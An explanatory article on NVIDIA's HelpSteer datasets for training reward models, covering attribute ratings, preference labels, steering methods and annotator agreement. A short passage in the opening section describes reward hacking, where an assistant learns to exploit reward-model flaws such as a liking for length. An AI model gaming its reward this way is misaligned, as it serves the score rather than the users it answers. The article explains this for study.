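# NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets: attribute ratings, preferences and written feedback for training reward models

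## Reward models, preference data and the HelpSteer releases

HelpSteer is a series of datasets in which paid annotators judge answers written by language models. NVIDIA published the first in November 2023 and four more by the middle of 2025, all under a licence that allows commercial use. They are meant mainly for training reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and score the answer. Developers use those scores to train chat assistants or to pick the best of several drafts. The datasets are small for their field, but reward models trained on them have repeatedly led public rankings.

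### From human judgements to an assistant

Developers first train a large language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not consistently answer questions. The process that turns it into an assistant is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or stronger models write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers, token by token. This teaches the model the form of a good answer, but not how other answers to the same prompt would compare, because each prompt has only one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, divides the field's data into demonstration datasets, which have a single answer per prompt, and preference datasets, which have several ranked answers.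 HelpSteer contains both kinds of data, since its edited answers are demonstrations and its pairwise comparisons are preference data. It also has ratings, which score each answer separately and don't directly rank answers.

An assistant in training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a reward model to score them. They typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a number. A regression reward model learns to predict annotators' ratings by minimising the squared error. A Bradley–Terry reward model, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons, learns from pairs of answers and only has to score the preferred one higher. Its scores therefore have no fixed zero or unit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score of −14.5 is meaningful only in comparison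 with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Another kind, the generative reward model, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each judgement costs more than a hundred times as much as one from a conventional reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train an assistant. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the assistant's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant also learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. If the reward model favours long answers, for example, the assistant will become wordy. This failure is known as reward hacking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that it increased as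 assistants became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the assistant.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the assistant on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

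which measures how much more probable the answer is under the assistant, $\pi$, than under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The standard loss for one pair, which also appears in *MetaSteer* (2026), is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y^+) - \beta\rho(y^-)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the assistant stays to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

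A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests without human judgement, and developers now train heavily on such verifiable rewards. There is no comparable test for whether a story is engaging, and Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why human preference data still matters.

### One prompt, judged in five forms

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. The request and both answers are invented.

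Answer A reads: "Sunlight is a mix of all the colours, and air scatters the blue part much more than the red part. So wherever you look in the sky, some blue light is heading for your eyes."

Answer B reads: "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, whose strength falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. Blue light has a shorter wavelength than red light, so it scatters more."

| Form of judgement | A plausible result |
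|---|---|
| Attribute ratings, each from 0 to 4 | A: helpfulness 4, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 1. B: helpfulness 2, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 3, verbosity 1 |
| Preference label, from −3 (A much better) to 3 (B much better) | −2, with the reason "A child could follow A but not B" |
| Written feedback on B | "The response is partially helpful. The physics is right and it keeps to two sentences, but a ten-year-old will not know what Rayleigh scattering or a fourth power is." |
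| Edit of B | "The sky is blue because air bounces blue light around much more than red light. That blue light then reaches you from every part of the sky." |
| Principles, applied to B | Accuracy of information: yes. Suitability for a child: no |

The preference label doesn't show why A won. A reward model trained only on this pair could just as easily learn to favor the word "sunlight". The ratings narrow down the reason, since the answers differ only in helpfulness and complexity, and the written feedback identifies the exact phrases that cause the problem. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract the principles from this feedback instead of having annotators write them.

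Annotators sometimes disagree about the quality of an answer even when they all prefer it. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* catalogue page gives an example in which a user wants a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. Three annotators compared two answers and gave scores of −1, −3 and −2, which the dataset records as an overall −2. All three preferred the same answer, but one found its code fully correct and the answer mostly helpful, while another found that the code inserted the wrong letter and rated the answer only partially helpful.

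### What the earlier open datasets lacked

The largest developers do not release the human judgements they collect. Meta said it had used over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*), but outsiders could not train on them. In 2023, everyone else had to rely on a handful of open datasets.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in April 2022, contains pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as more helpful or more harmless. For Open Assistant, released in April 2023, volunteers ranked answers and rated them for quality, creativity and humour. UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people to annotate answers.

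Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HELPSTEER* that a model trained only on which response people preferred can mistake an incidental feature, above all length, for what they liked, as in the sky example. Open Assistant included ratings for attributes such as creativity and humour, but these explained little about quality, with correlations of only 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humour. It also had few examples of tasks such as summarising or rewriting a supplied text, perhaps because long reference documents put volunteers off.

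GPT-4's labels were better than careless human ones, but their accuracy was limited. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picks the right answer in 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test, and tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Companies faced a further obstacle because OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from GPT-4's output. There was still a need for human judgements that were detailed enough to show the reasons behind them and free for commercial use.

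### The releases

Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA is the first author of every paper in the series. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced pairwise labels to the series, and *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced feedback and edits.

| Release | Date | Size | Form of judgement | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 37,120 rated answers | Five attribute ratings | About 200, in the US |
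| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts | The same five ratings | About 1,000, in the US |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs, or 9,125 with ties | Preference labels with written reasons | Same annotation effort as HelpSteer2 |
| HelpSteer3 feedback and edits | March 2025 | 81,642 answers with feedback; 14,461 edited answers; 3,274 answers with a good and a bad edit | Written feedback; edits based on it | Over 7,000, in more than 80 countries and regions |
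| HelpSteer3-Preference | Data March 2025, paper May 2025 | 40,476 pairs, including ties | Preference labels with written reasons | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |

The dataset sizes are not all directly comparable, because some count rated answers, some count pairs and others count edits. The two preference sets are best compared at 40,476 and 9,125 pairs, since both figures include ties. Two papers use the name HelpSteer3, but NVIDIA distributes the preferences, feedback and edits as subsets of one dataset. The preference labels cover the same prompts and answers as the feedback.

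The prompts and answers changed between releases as much as the form of judgement did. For the first release, a single 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model generated four answers to each prompt, and many prompts contained a long business-style document to summarise or search. The answers averaged just under 500 characters. For HelpSteer2, the team took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and drew the answers from several generations of NVIDIA models, an outside model and some human writers. The average answer length tripled. The team left out code and languages other than English because its annotators could not be expected to judge them.

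HelpSteer3 brought back code and non-English tasks, with specialists to judge them. General requests make up 46.0% of its preference pairs, code 21.9%, languages other than English 19.9%, and science, engineering and mathematics 12.2%. The pairs cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, and the answers come from 17 models licensed for commercial use.

HelpSteer3 appears to be the latest numbered release as of December 2026. NVIDIA's catalogue lists it as version 1.0, last updated on 18 March 2025, but the company kept using it after that. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes one of NVIDIA's open language models, trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data and votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture for RLHF. In October 2026 NVIDIA released post-training datasets along with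 the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), so newer human judgements may be public under another name.

### Benchmarks for reward models and assistants

The HelpSteer papers measure success on two kinds of benchmark. One kind tests reward models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and the score is how often the model identifies the better one.

- RewardBench has 2,985 such tasks in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
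- RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and varies length and formatting so that the worse answer is sometimes the more impressive-looking one.
- JudgeBench asks for the correct answer to be told from an incorrect one in general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding.

The 2024 results were scores on RewardBench, but by May 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on it, and Wang and colleagues switched to the two harder tests.

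Assistants face prompts without a fixed answer, and another language model does the marking.

- MT Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.
- AlpacaEval 2 sets mostly easy prompts and reports how often the judge prefers the assistant's answer to a baseline model's, in a version that corrects for length.
- Arena Hard does the same kind of comparison on 500 difficult prompts from real users of Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena.

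MT Bench scores in the 2023 paper are not directly comparable with those in the later papers. The 2023 paper used GPT-4 as the judge and the later ones used GPT-4 Turbo, so a difference between an early and a late score may come partly from the change of judge.

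## The five rated attributes

HelpSteer annotators give each answer a whole number from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each score on each scale has a written description, which NVIDIA carried over almost word for word from the first release to HelpSteer2. Some of the names are misleading, because "correctness" covers more than truth and a 4 for complexity or verbosity does not mean a better answer.

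### What the scales measure

| Attribute | What earns a 4 | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The answer fully meets the spirit of the request | It helps in part but misses the user's overall goal |
| Correctness | It has no errors, omits nothing necessary and completes the task | It mixes true and false information, or completes the task with moderate success |
| Coherence | It is clear and consistent throughout | It has some contradictions, confusing statements or passages that are hard to follow |
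| Complexity | An expert could have written it, in technical language | Someone with a high-school education can probably follow it |
| Verbosity | It is particularly long or wordy for what the user asked | It is of average length for the request |

Helpfulness is the overall rating of a response. Correctness covers both accuracy and completeness. An answer that omits a small detail can still get a 3, but one with a single misleading claim or invented fact gets at most a 2. In an example from the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, the user supplies a paragraph about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response only copies the paragraph's first sentence. It introduces no errors, but it gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, presumably because it leaves out nearly everything a summary needed.

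Coherence covers whether a reader can follow the answer, as well as repetition and shifts of style. It has little to do with truth. For example, in the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 3 for coherence and 0 for correctness.

Complexity and verbosity describe an answer without judging its quality. The 2023 paper presents complexity as intellectual depth, but the scale is mostly about vocabulary and sentence structure, so a profound answer in plain words should score low. Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt asks for, whether the length comes from padding or rich detail. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different scores if their prompts differ. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose.

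In another example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the task is to answer yes or no to whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A second response gives the same answer as a full sentence and gets one point less for helpfulness.

NVIDIA's team did not make this distinction at first. It used the ratings in SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write answers matching requested scores, and in 2023 it requested a 4 on all five scales. For HelpSteer2, which has longer answers, Wang and colleagues got better results by requesting a 2 for both complexity and verbosity.

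### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. The answers and ratings here are invented.

Answer A reads: "About ten minutes in boiling water."

Answer B reads: "Proteins in the albumen begin to denature at roughly 62 °C, whereas those in the yolk set firmly only near 70 °C. Conduction through the albumen delays the yolk, so full coagulation requires immersion in boiling water for four minutes."

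| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The chemistry in B is correct, but the user only wanted to know the cooking time, and four minutes leaves the yolk runny. An annotator could defend a 2 for correctness, since the answer mixes true and false information. Both rows add up to 12, so the two answers tie if the five scores are averaged.

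### Why a bare preference is not enough

A preference label doesn't record why one answer was preferred, as the sky example showed. If longer answers usually win, a reward model can learn to score length, and only the pairs in which the shorter answer won discourage this. The HelpSteer papers present attribute ratings as the remedy. Their reward model has five outputs, one per scale, so it predicts verbosity separately from helpfulness. A long, useless answer is rated high for verbosity and low for helpfulness, which teaches the model to distinguish the two.

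Separate scores also let a developer adjust how much length counts for or against an answer, which a reward model with a single output doesn't allow. To test their 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights for combining its five outputs. They chose 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, so wordiness lowered an answer's score. They picked these weights to suit that benchmark, so the exact values shouldn't be taken too seriously.

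There is good evidence that people reward features they weren't asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said which qualities they valued in AI answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text-based measures of the qualities in the survey.

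A separate verbosity score won't remove length bias from the helpfulness scores if annotators themselves mistake length for quality. HelpSteer2 seems to have largely avoided this problem. The correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters in an answer is only 0.08, down from 0.20 in the first release. Training a model on those helpfulness scores alone would do little to make it favour long answers, so some of the benefit that the team credits to the separate attributes may come from the helpfulness labels themselves.

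### Are there really five attributes?

The five scales are useful only if they measure different things, which the HelpSteer papers test indirectly by correlating each attribute with helpfulness. A Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one rating that can be predicted from the other with a straight line.

| Attribute | Mean in HelpSteer | Mean in HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
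|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

For the first release, Wang and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes. It explained 73.0% of the variance, which they took as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found each attribute's contribution statistically significant, but with 37,120 answers even a tiny effect can be significant.

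Helpfulness and correctness overlap even more in HelpSteer2. Their correlation is 0.94, which means that correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Predicting an answer's helpfulness from its correctness score alone would give a typical error of about 0.4 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

The wording of the guidelines probably explains part of this. An answer can't get full marks for correctness unless it does everything the user asked, and doing what the user asked is also most of what helpfulness means. The copied sentence about blue light failed on both scales, apparently for the same reason.

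A halo effect, in which people's general impression of something influences how they judge its particular qualities, could also contribute. Each HelpSteer annotator scored all five attributes of an answer, so someone who liked an answer might have been lenient about its facts. Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. However, a strong halo effect should also have made coherence correlate closely with helpfulness, and that correlation is only 0.50 in HelpSteer2.

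Helpfulness may also really depend on correctness, since a wrong answer is rarely much use. All of these explanations can be true at once, and the correlation doesn't show which ones are. A cleaner test would have one group rate correctness and another rate helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because factual accuracy matters more to the overall verdict once nearly every answer is coherent. But the ratings were also collected differently. One annotator rated each answer in the first release, while HelpSteer2 used at least three and dropped answers on which they disagreed widely about helpfulness. Removing noise from two ratings raises the correlation between them even if the underlying qualities are no more closely related. HelpSteer2's scores were also more spread out, with standard deviations of about 1.27 for both attributes, up from about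 1.0, which also tends to raise the correlation.

Complexity and verbosity are clearly separate from helpfulness and easier for software to judge. *BoRP* (2026) compared the scores of five automatic evaluators with the human ratings in HelpSteer2. The best correlations were 0.79 for complexity and 0.70 for verbosity, but only 0.57 for coherence and 0.55 for correctness. A program can estimate length and vocabulary from the text alone, but it needs outside knowledge to check facts. Even on verbosity, one language-model judge that correlated reasonably well with people (0.62) scored only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the actual values. The judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as people did but gave them different scores.

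### Why coherence stopped separating answers

The answers in the first release all came from one model, which sometimes wrote confusingly. HelpSteer2 used mostly stronger models, and the mean coherence score rose to 3.64 out of 4. Coherence became less correlated with helpfulness because most answers got a 4, and coherence can't explain why one of those answers is more helpful than another. An incoherent answer would presumably still be just as unhelpful.

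For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues also examined the reasons that annotators wrote for their preferences. They searched the reasons for words associated with each attribute, then had a language model classify them. In both analyses, helpfulness and correctness came up most often, followed by coherence and verbosity, then complexity. The team thought that coherence came up less often because both answers in a pair were usually perfectly coherent.

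In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, however, Wang and colleagues found words related to coherence in 49.5% of the reasons annotators gave for their preferences, words related to correctness in 49.4%, and words about verbosity in 31.2%. Annotators who compare two answers side by side may notice differences in clarity that a 0-to-4 scale is too coarse to record. The counts are rough because a single word such as "accurate" was enough to assign a reason to an attribute. The tasks had also changed. Annotators mentioned complexity more often in reasons about code than in other reasons, probably because the guidelines for code stressed readability.

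### Hard cases

The correctness rating measures how correctly a response answers the particular request, so a reward model trained on it doesn't learn to detect truth as such. Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, the country, and the model gives an accurate figure for the American state. Under the guidelines, the answer should get a 0 for correctness because the model attempted the wrong task, even if every statement in it is true. It can still get a 4 for coherence.

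Refusals are harder to rate. A model without internet access can't know the current weather in Oslo, and the honest response is to say so. On a literal reading of the scale, that response gets a 0 for correctness because the model hasn't attempted the task, and an invented forecast also gets a 0. The HelpSteer2 guidelines add that declining for lack of internet access should score higher than making up facts, but they don't specify the scores, so one careful annotator might give the refusal a 2 and another a 4. Refusals of dangerous requests raise a similar problem. Annotators marked safety separately, as a pass or a fail, but the helpfulness scale has no guidance on how useful such a refusal is.

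Some questions have a false premise, such as "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" (he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect), and a good answer corrects it. HelpSteer2's annotators could tick a box when an answer failed to do this, and other boxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information. They could also record that they were unsure of their correctness score, for instance when they could not verify a key fact. Under the guidelines, the best response to a request that is too vague to answer may be a clarifying question.

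A fictional story about a lighthouse keeper has no facts to check, so its correctness score depends only on completeness, meaning whether it has the requested length, characters and ending. A dull story that follows every instruction would get 4 for both correctness and coherence. Its dullness could lower only the helpfulness score, because none of the other scales covers imagination or interest. Annotators would probably disagree more about whether a story is dull than about whether a character is missing.

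### Steering several attributes at once

Other researchers have used the ratings to control models without retraining them. They use activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes for each token, as it generates text. Controlling several qualities at once is difficult because a change that improves one can worsen another.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced a method called MAT-STEER, which replaces an activation $a$ with

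$$f(a) = a + \sum_{t} G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t a + b_t).$$

Each attribute $t$ has a steering vector $\theta_t$ and a gate $G_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the vector applies to a given token. The weights $w_t$ and $b_t$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Training makes the activations of low-rated answers resemble those of high-rated ones. It also keeps the gates close to 0 on answers that are already good, and makes the vectors more nearly perpendicular to one another so that they interfere less.

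The steering method MAT-STEER was trained on 500 high-rated and 500 low-rated HelpSteer examples per attribute. To compare it with nine alternatives, GPT-4o scored each answer on all five scales, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-STEER beat all nine, with win rates from 55.8% to 74.4%.

Those win rates are hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues treated a 3 or 4 as desirable on every scale, including complexity and verbosity. By this standard the two answers about the egg would tie. Some of the wins may have gone to answers that were merely longer or more technical.

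*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a method called MSRS to reduce verbosity and raise helpfulness and coherence. MSRS steers the model's activations along one set of directions shared by all the attributes and a separate set for each attribute. With MSRS, the scores GPT-4o gave Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses rose from 3.76 to 3.89 for helpfulness and from 3.41 to 3.96 for coherence, and fell from 2.33 to 2.04 for verbosity.

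These gains did not appear in a second test. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same Llama model with the same 500 prompts, and gave the GPT-4o judge HelpSteer's description of every rating level. They noted that verbosity describes length, not quality, and reversed its direction when they trained MAT-STEER. Without steering, the model averaged 3.47 for helpfulness, 3.68 for coherence and 2.71 for verbosity. The table shows how much each method changed those averages.

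| Method | Change in helpfulness (a rise is the aim) | Change in coherence (a rise is the aim) | Change in verbosity (a fall is the aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| MSRS | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| MAT-STEER | −0.24 | −0.23 | +0.19 |

MSRS and MAT-STEER both lowered helpfulness and coherence, and neither made the answers more concise. ORBIT barely raised helpfulness and modestly improved coherence and concision. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced ORBIT, so the other two methods may not have had the best settings, although they were run with the released code.

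ORBIT, the method that did best, also didn't use the human ratings to find its steering directions. It took only questions and a scoring guide from HelpSteer. It finds the directions by comparing the model's activations under contrasting prompts, such as one that encourages concise answers and one that encourages the opposite. When an activation points away from the desired qualities, ORBIT rotates it towards them.

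### Fitting different users' priorities

A single reward score reflects what annotators want on average. Separate ratings let researchers test whether a model can serve someone with other priorities, such as a beginner who wants short, simple answers. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from HelpSteer2. A user profile sets a target level for each attribute, and five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 possible profiles. For each prompt, the model chooses between two answers, and the correct choice is the one whose human ratings are closer to the profile.

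Ordinary reward models did about as well as chance (50%) across the profiles. They tended to favour answers with high ratings on every attribute, which suits only some of the profiles. Adams and colleagues got better results by giving a language model five similar rated examples, having it estimate the ratings of both answers, and then calculating which answer was closer to the profile. On a sample of 50 profiles, some with targets for only one or a few attributes, this method chose correctly 59.0% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Describing the profile in the prompt instead gave 52.0% and 57.2%.

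Many of these profiles don't match what any real person would want. Few people want an answer that is wrong or incomprehensible, yet only 200 of the 3,125 profiles, about 6%, have a target of at least 3 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence together. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are also nearly identical, so hardly any answers fit a profile that is high on one and low on the other. When profiles covered all five attributes, the prompting method did no better than chance. It held up better on a second dataset about moral values, which the team suggested was because those attributes were less correlated.

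Preference studies also use different definitions of verbosity. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) had crowd workers compare answers to HelpSteer2 prompts, weighing helpfulness and verbosity equally. Its instructions defined verbosity as how appropriate the length was. This definition judges an answer's length rather than describing it, so the results can't be compared with HelpSteer's verbosity scores.

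The five scales may also miss much of what makes an answer suit a particular person. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) collected human choices between more and less personalised answers, and used a reward model to estimate the HelpSteer2 attributes of each answer. None of the attributes correlated much with people's choices. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that information about an individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants' combined preferences improved them by 1.11. Participants differed consistently, especially in how much they liked longer answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well.

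## Annotators, agreement and discarded labels

NVIDIA hired most of its annotators through Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgements to AI developers. For the first HelpSteer, one person rated each answer. From HelpSteer2 on, the team assigned at least three people to each answer so it could measure how closely they agreed and discard outlying ratings. The remaining labels agree closely, though partly because the team selected them for agreement.

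### From one annotator per answer to several

For the first release, Wang and colleagues started from 10,459 prompts, about half from Scale AI and the rest generated from templates. About 200 annotators rated four answers to each prompt. To join the project, annotators had to complete preliminary assignments, including an English test, then take a training course and rate 35 sample answers.

Annotators rated each answer separately, which took less work than comparing all six pairs that four answers form. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. The dataset contains 37,120 answers, about 89% of the 41,836 it would have with four per prompt. Only one annotator rated each answer, so there was no way to tell whether a second would have given the same scores.

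Wang and colleagues changed nearly every part of this procedure for HelpSteer2. They used clustering software to sort the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, so that a few popular topics would not dominate. A language model graded each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, based on how many instructions and constraints it contained. The team also sampled evenly across these levels, except that they gave the highest level twice the weight of any other.

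Each prompt now had two answers instead of four, which reduced the load on annotators. The two answers always came from different sources, and the same person rated them one after the other. A much better answer was supposed to get a much higher helpfulness score, and seeing both answers made it easier to score them this way.

After early tests, the team was convinced that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, so it had three people rate each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated it too. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, which suggests that about a fifth needed the extra two. The work took about 1,000 annotators, up from 200.

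### Weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators give the same score. It can be misleading, because two people who give almost everything a 4 will usually agree even if neither has read the answers. It also counts a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 0 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa corrects for both problems:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

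$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which the first annotator gave score $i$ and the second gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, if each annotator kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to answers at random. The fraction is therefore the mean squared difference between the two annotators' scores, divided by the value expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

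Suppose three annotators rate four answers.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A and B differ by one point on two answers, so their mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The chance value is the average of the 16 squared differences between each of A's four scores and each of B's, which is 4.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/4.5 = 0.89.

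A and C give identical scores to three of the four answers, one more than A and B do. But they differ by four points on the last, so their mean squared difference is 16/4 = 4. The value expected by chance is 5, so kappa is only 1 − 4/5 = 0.20.

### How closely the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
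|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements in the middle row included clearer guidelines, which the team and Scale AI wrote for awkward cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others, and the team began to keep only the three ratings of each answer that were closest to one another. The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 therefore reflects both better judging and the removal of dissenting ratings, and the published figures don't separate the two.

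The final filter used only the helpfulness ratings. It raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which is further evidence that the first two scales measure nearly the same thing.

Kappa is only about 0.43 for coherence and complexity, but annotators did not necessarily disagree more on these attributes. Kappa also depends on how much the scores vary, and most answers in HelpSteer2 got a 4 for coherence. The released scores have a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, so the mean squared difference expected by chance (twice the variance) is about 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.84 for coherence. A kappa of 0.791 then implies an actual mean squared difference of about 0.7 for helpfulness, and a kappa of 0.428 implies about 0.5 for coherence. These estimates are rough, because the released scores combine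 several ratings and vary less than individual ones, but they don't suggest larger disagreements about coherence. Its kappa is low because the answers differed so little in coherence that even small disagreements hid most of the differences.

The preference labels, on a scale from −3 to 3, show the same rise.

| Preference labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, as collected | 0.489 |
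| HelpSteer2-Preference, closest three with a spread of at most 2 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, ties also removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered, ties included | 0.890 |

Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3-Preference's annotator agreement of 0.890 with the earlier dataset's 0.878. But the 0.890 includes ties and the 0.878 excludes them, so the earlier dataset's figure with ties, 0.843, is the fairer comparison. On that basis, agreement improved by about 0.05 instead of 0.01.

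### The filter, step by step

Wang and colleagues derive each preference label from three to five independent judgements of the same pair of answers.

1. Keep the three judgements that are closest to one another.
2. If those three span more than two points, drop the pair.
3. Otherwise, take their average and round it to the nearest whole number.
4. If the result is 0, count the pair as a tie and leave it out of training.

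The first two rows of the table below are the team's own examples, and the third is invented.

| Judgements | Closest three | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average −0.33, a tie |
| −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | Average −1.67, recorded as −2 |

In the last row, the final label is a clear −2, even though two of the five annotators preferred the other answer, one of them strongly.

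Step 2 removed 10% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and 22% of the remainder were ties, which left about 70 of every 100 pairs for training. Annotators could not declare two answers equal, so a tie usually means that they disagreed about which answer was slightly better.

The team filtered the HelpSteer2 ratings in a similar way, using the helpfulness scores. If the three closest scores for either answer spanned more than two points, the team dropped both answers to that prompt. This also removed about 10% of the data.

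NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations collected for HelpSteer2. The agreement rules probably account for less than half of that loss. Keeping three ratings out of an average of 3.41, and then dropping a tenth of the answers, would discard about 21% of the ratings. If the average counts every rating collected, the other 29 percentage points must have come from quality checks, including the removal of all work by some annotators.

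### Why the filter raises kappa by itself

Selecting the closest ratings increases agreement even if nobody judges any better. If two annotators ignored the answers and each tossed a coin, giving a 4 for heads and a 0 for tails, their kappa would be 0.

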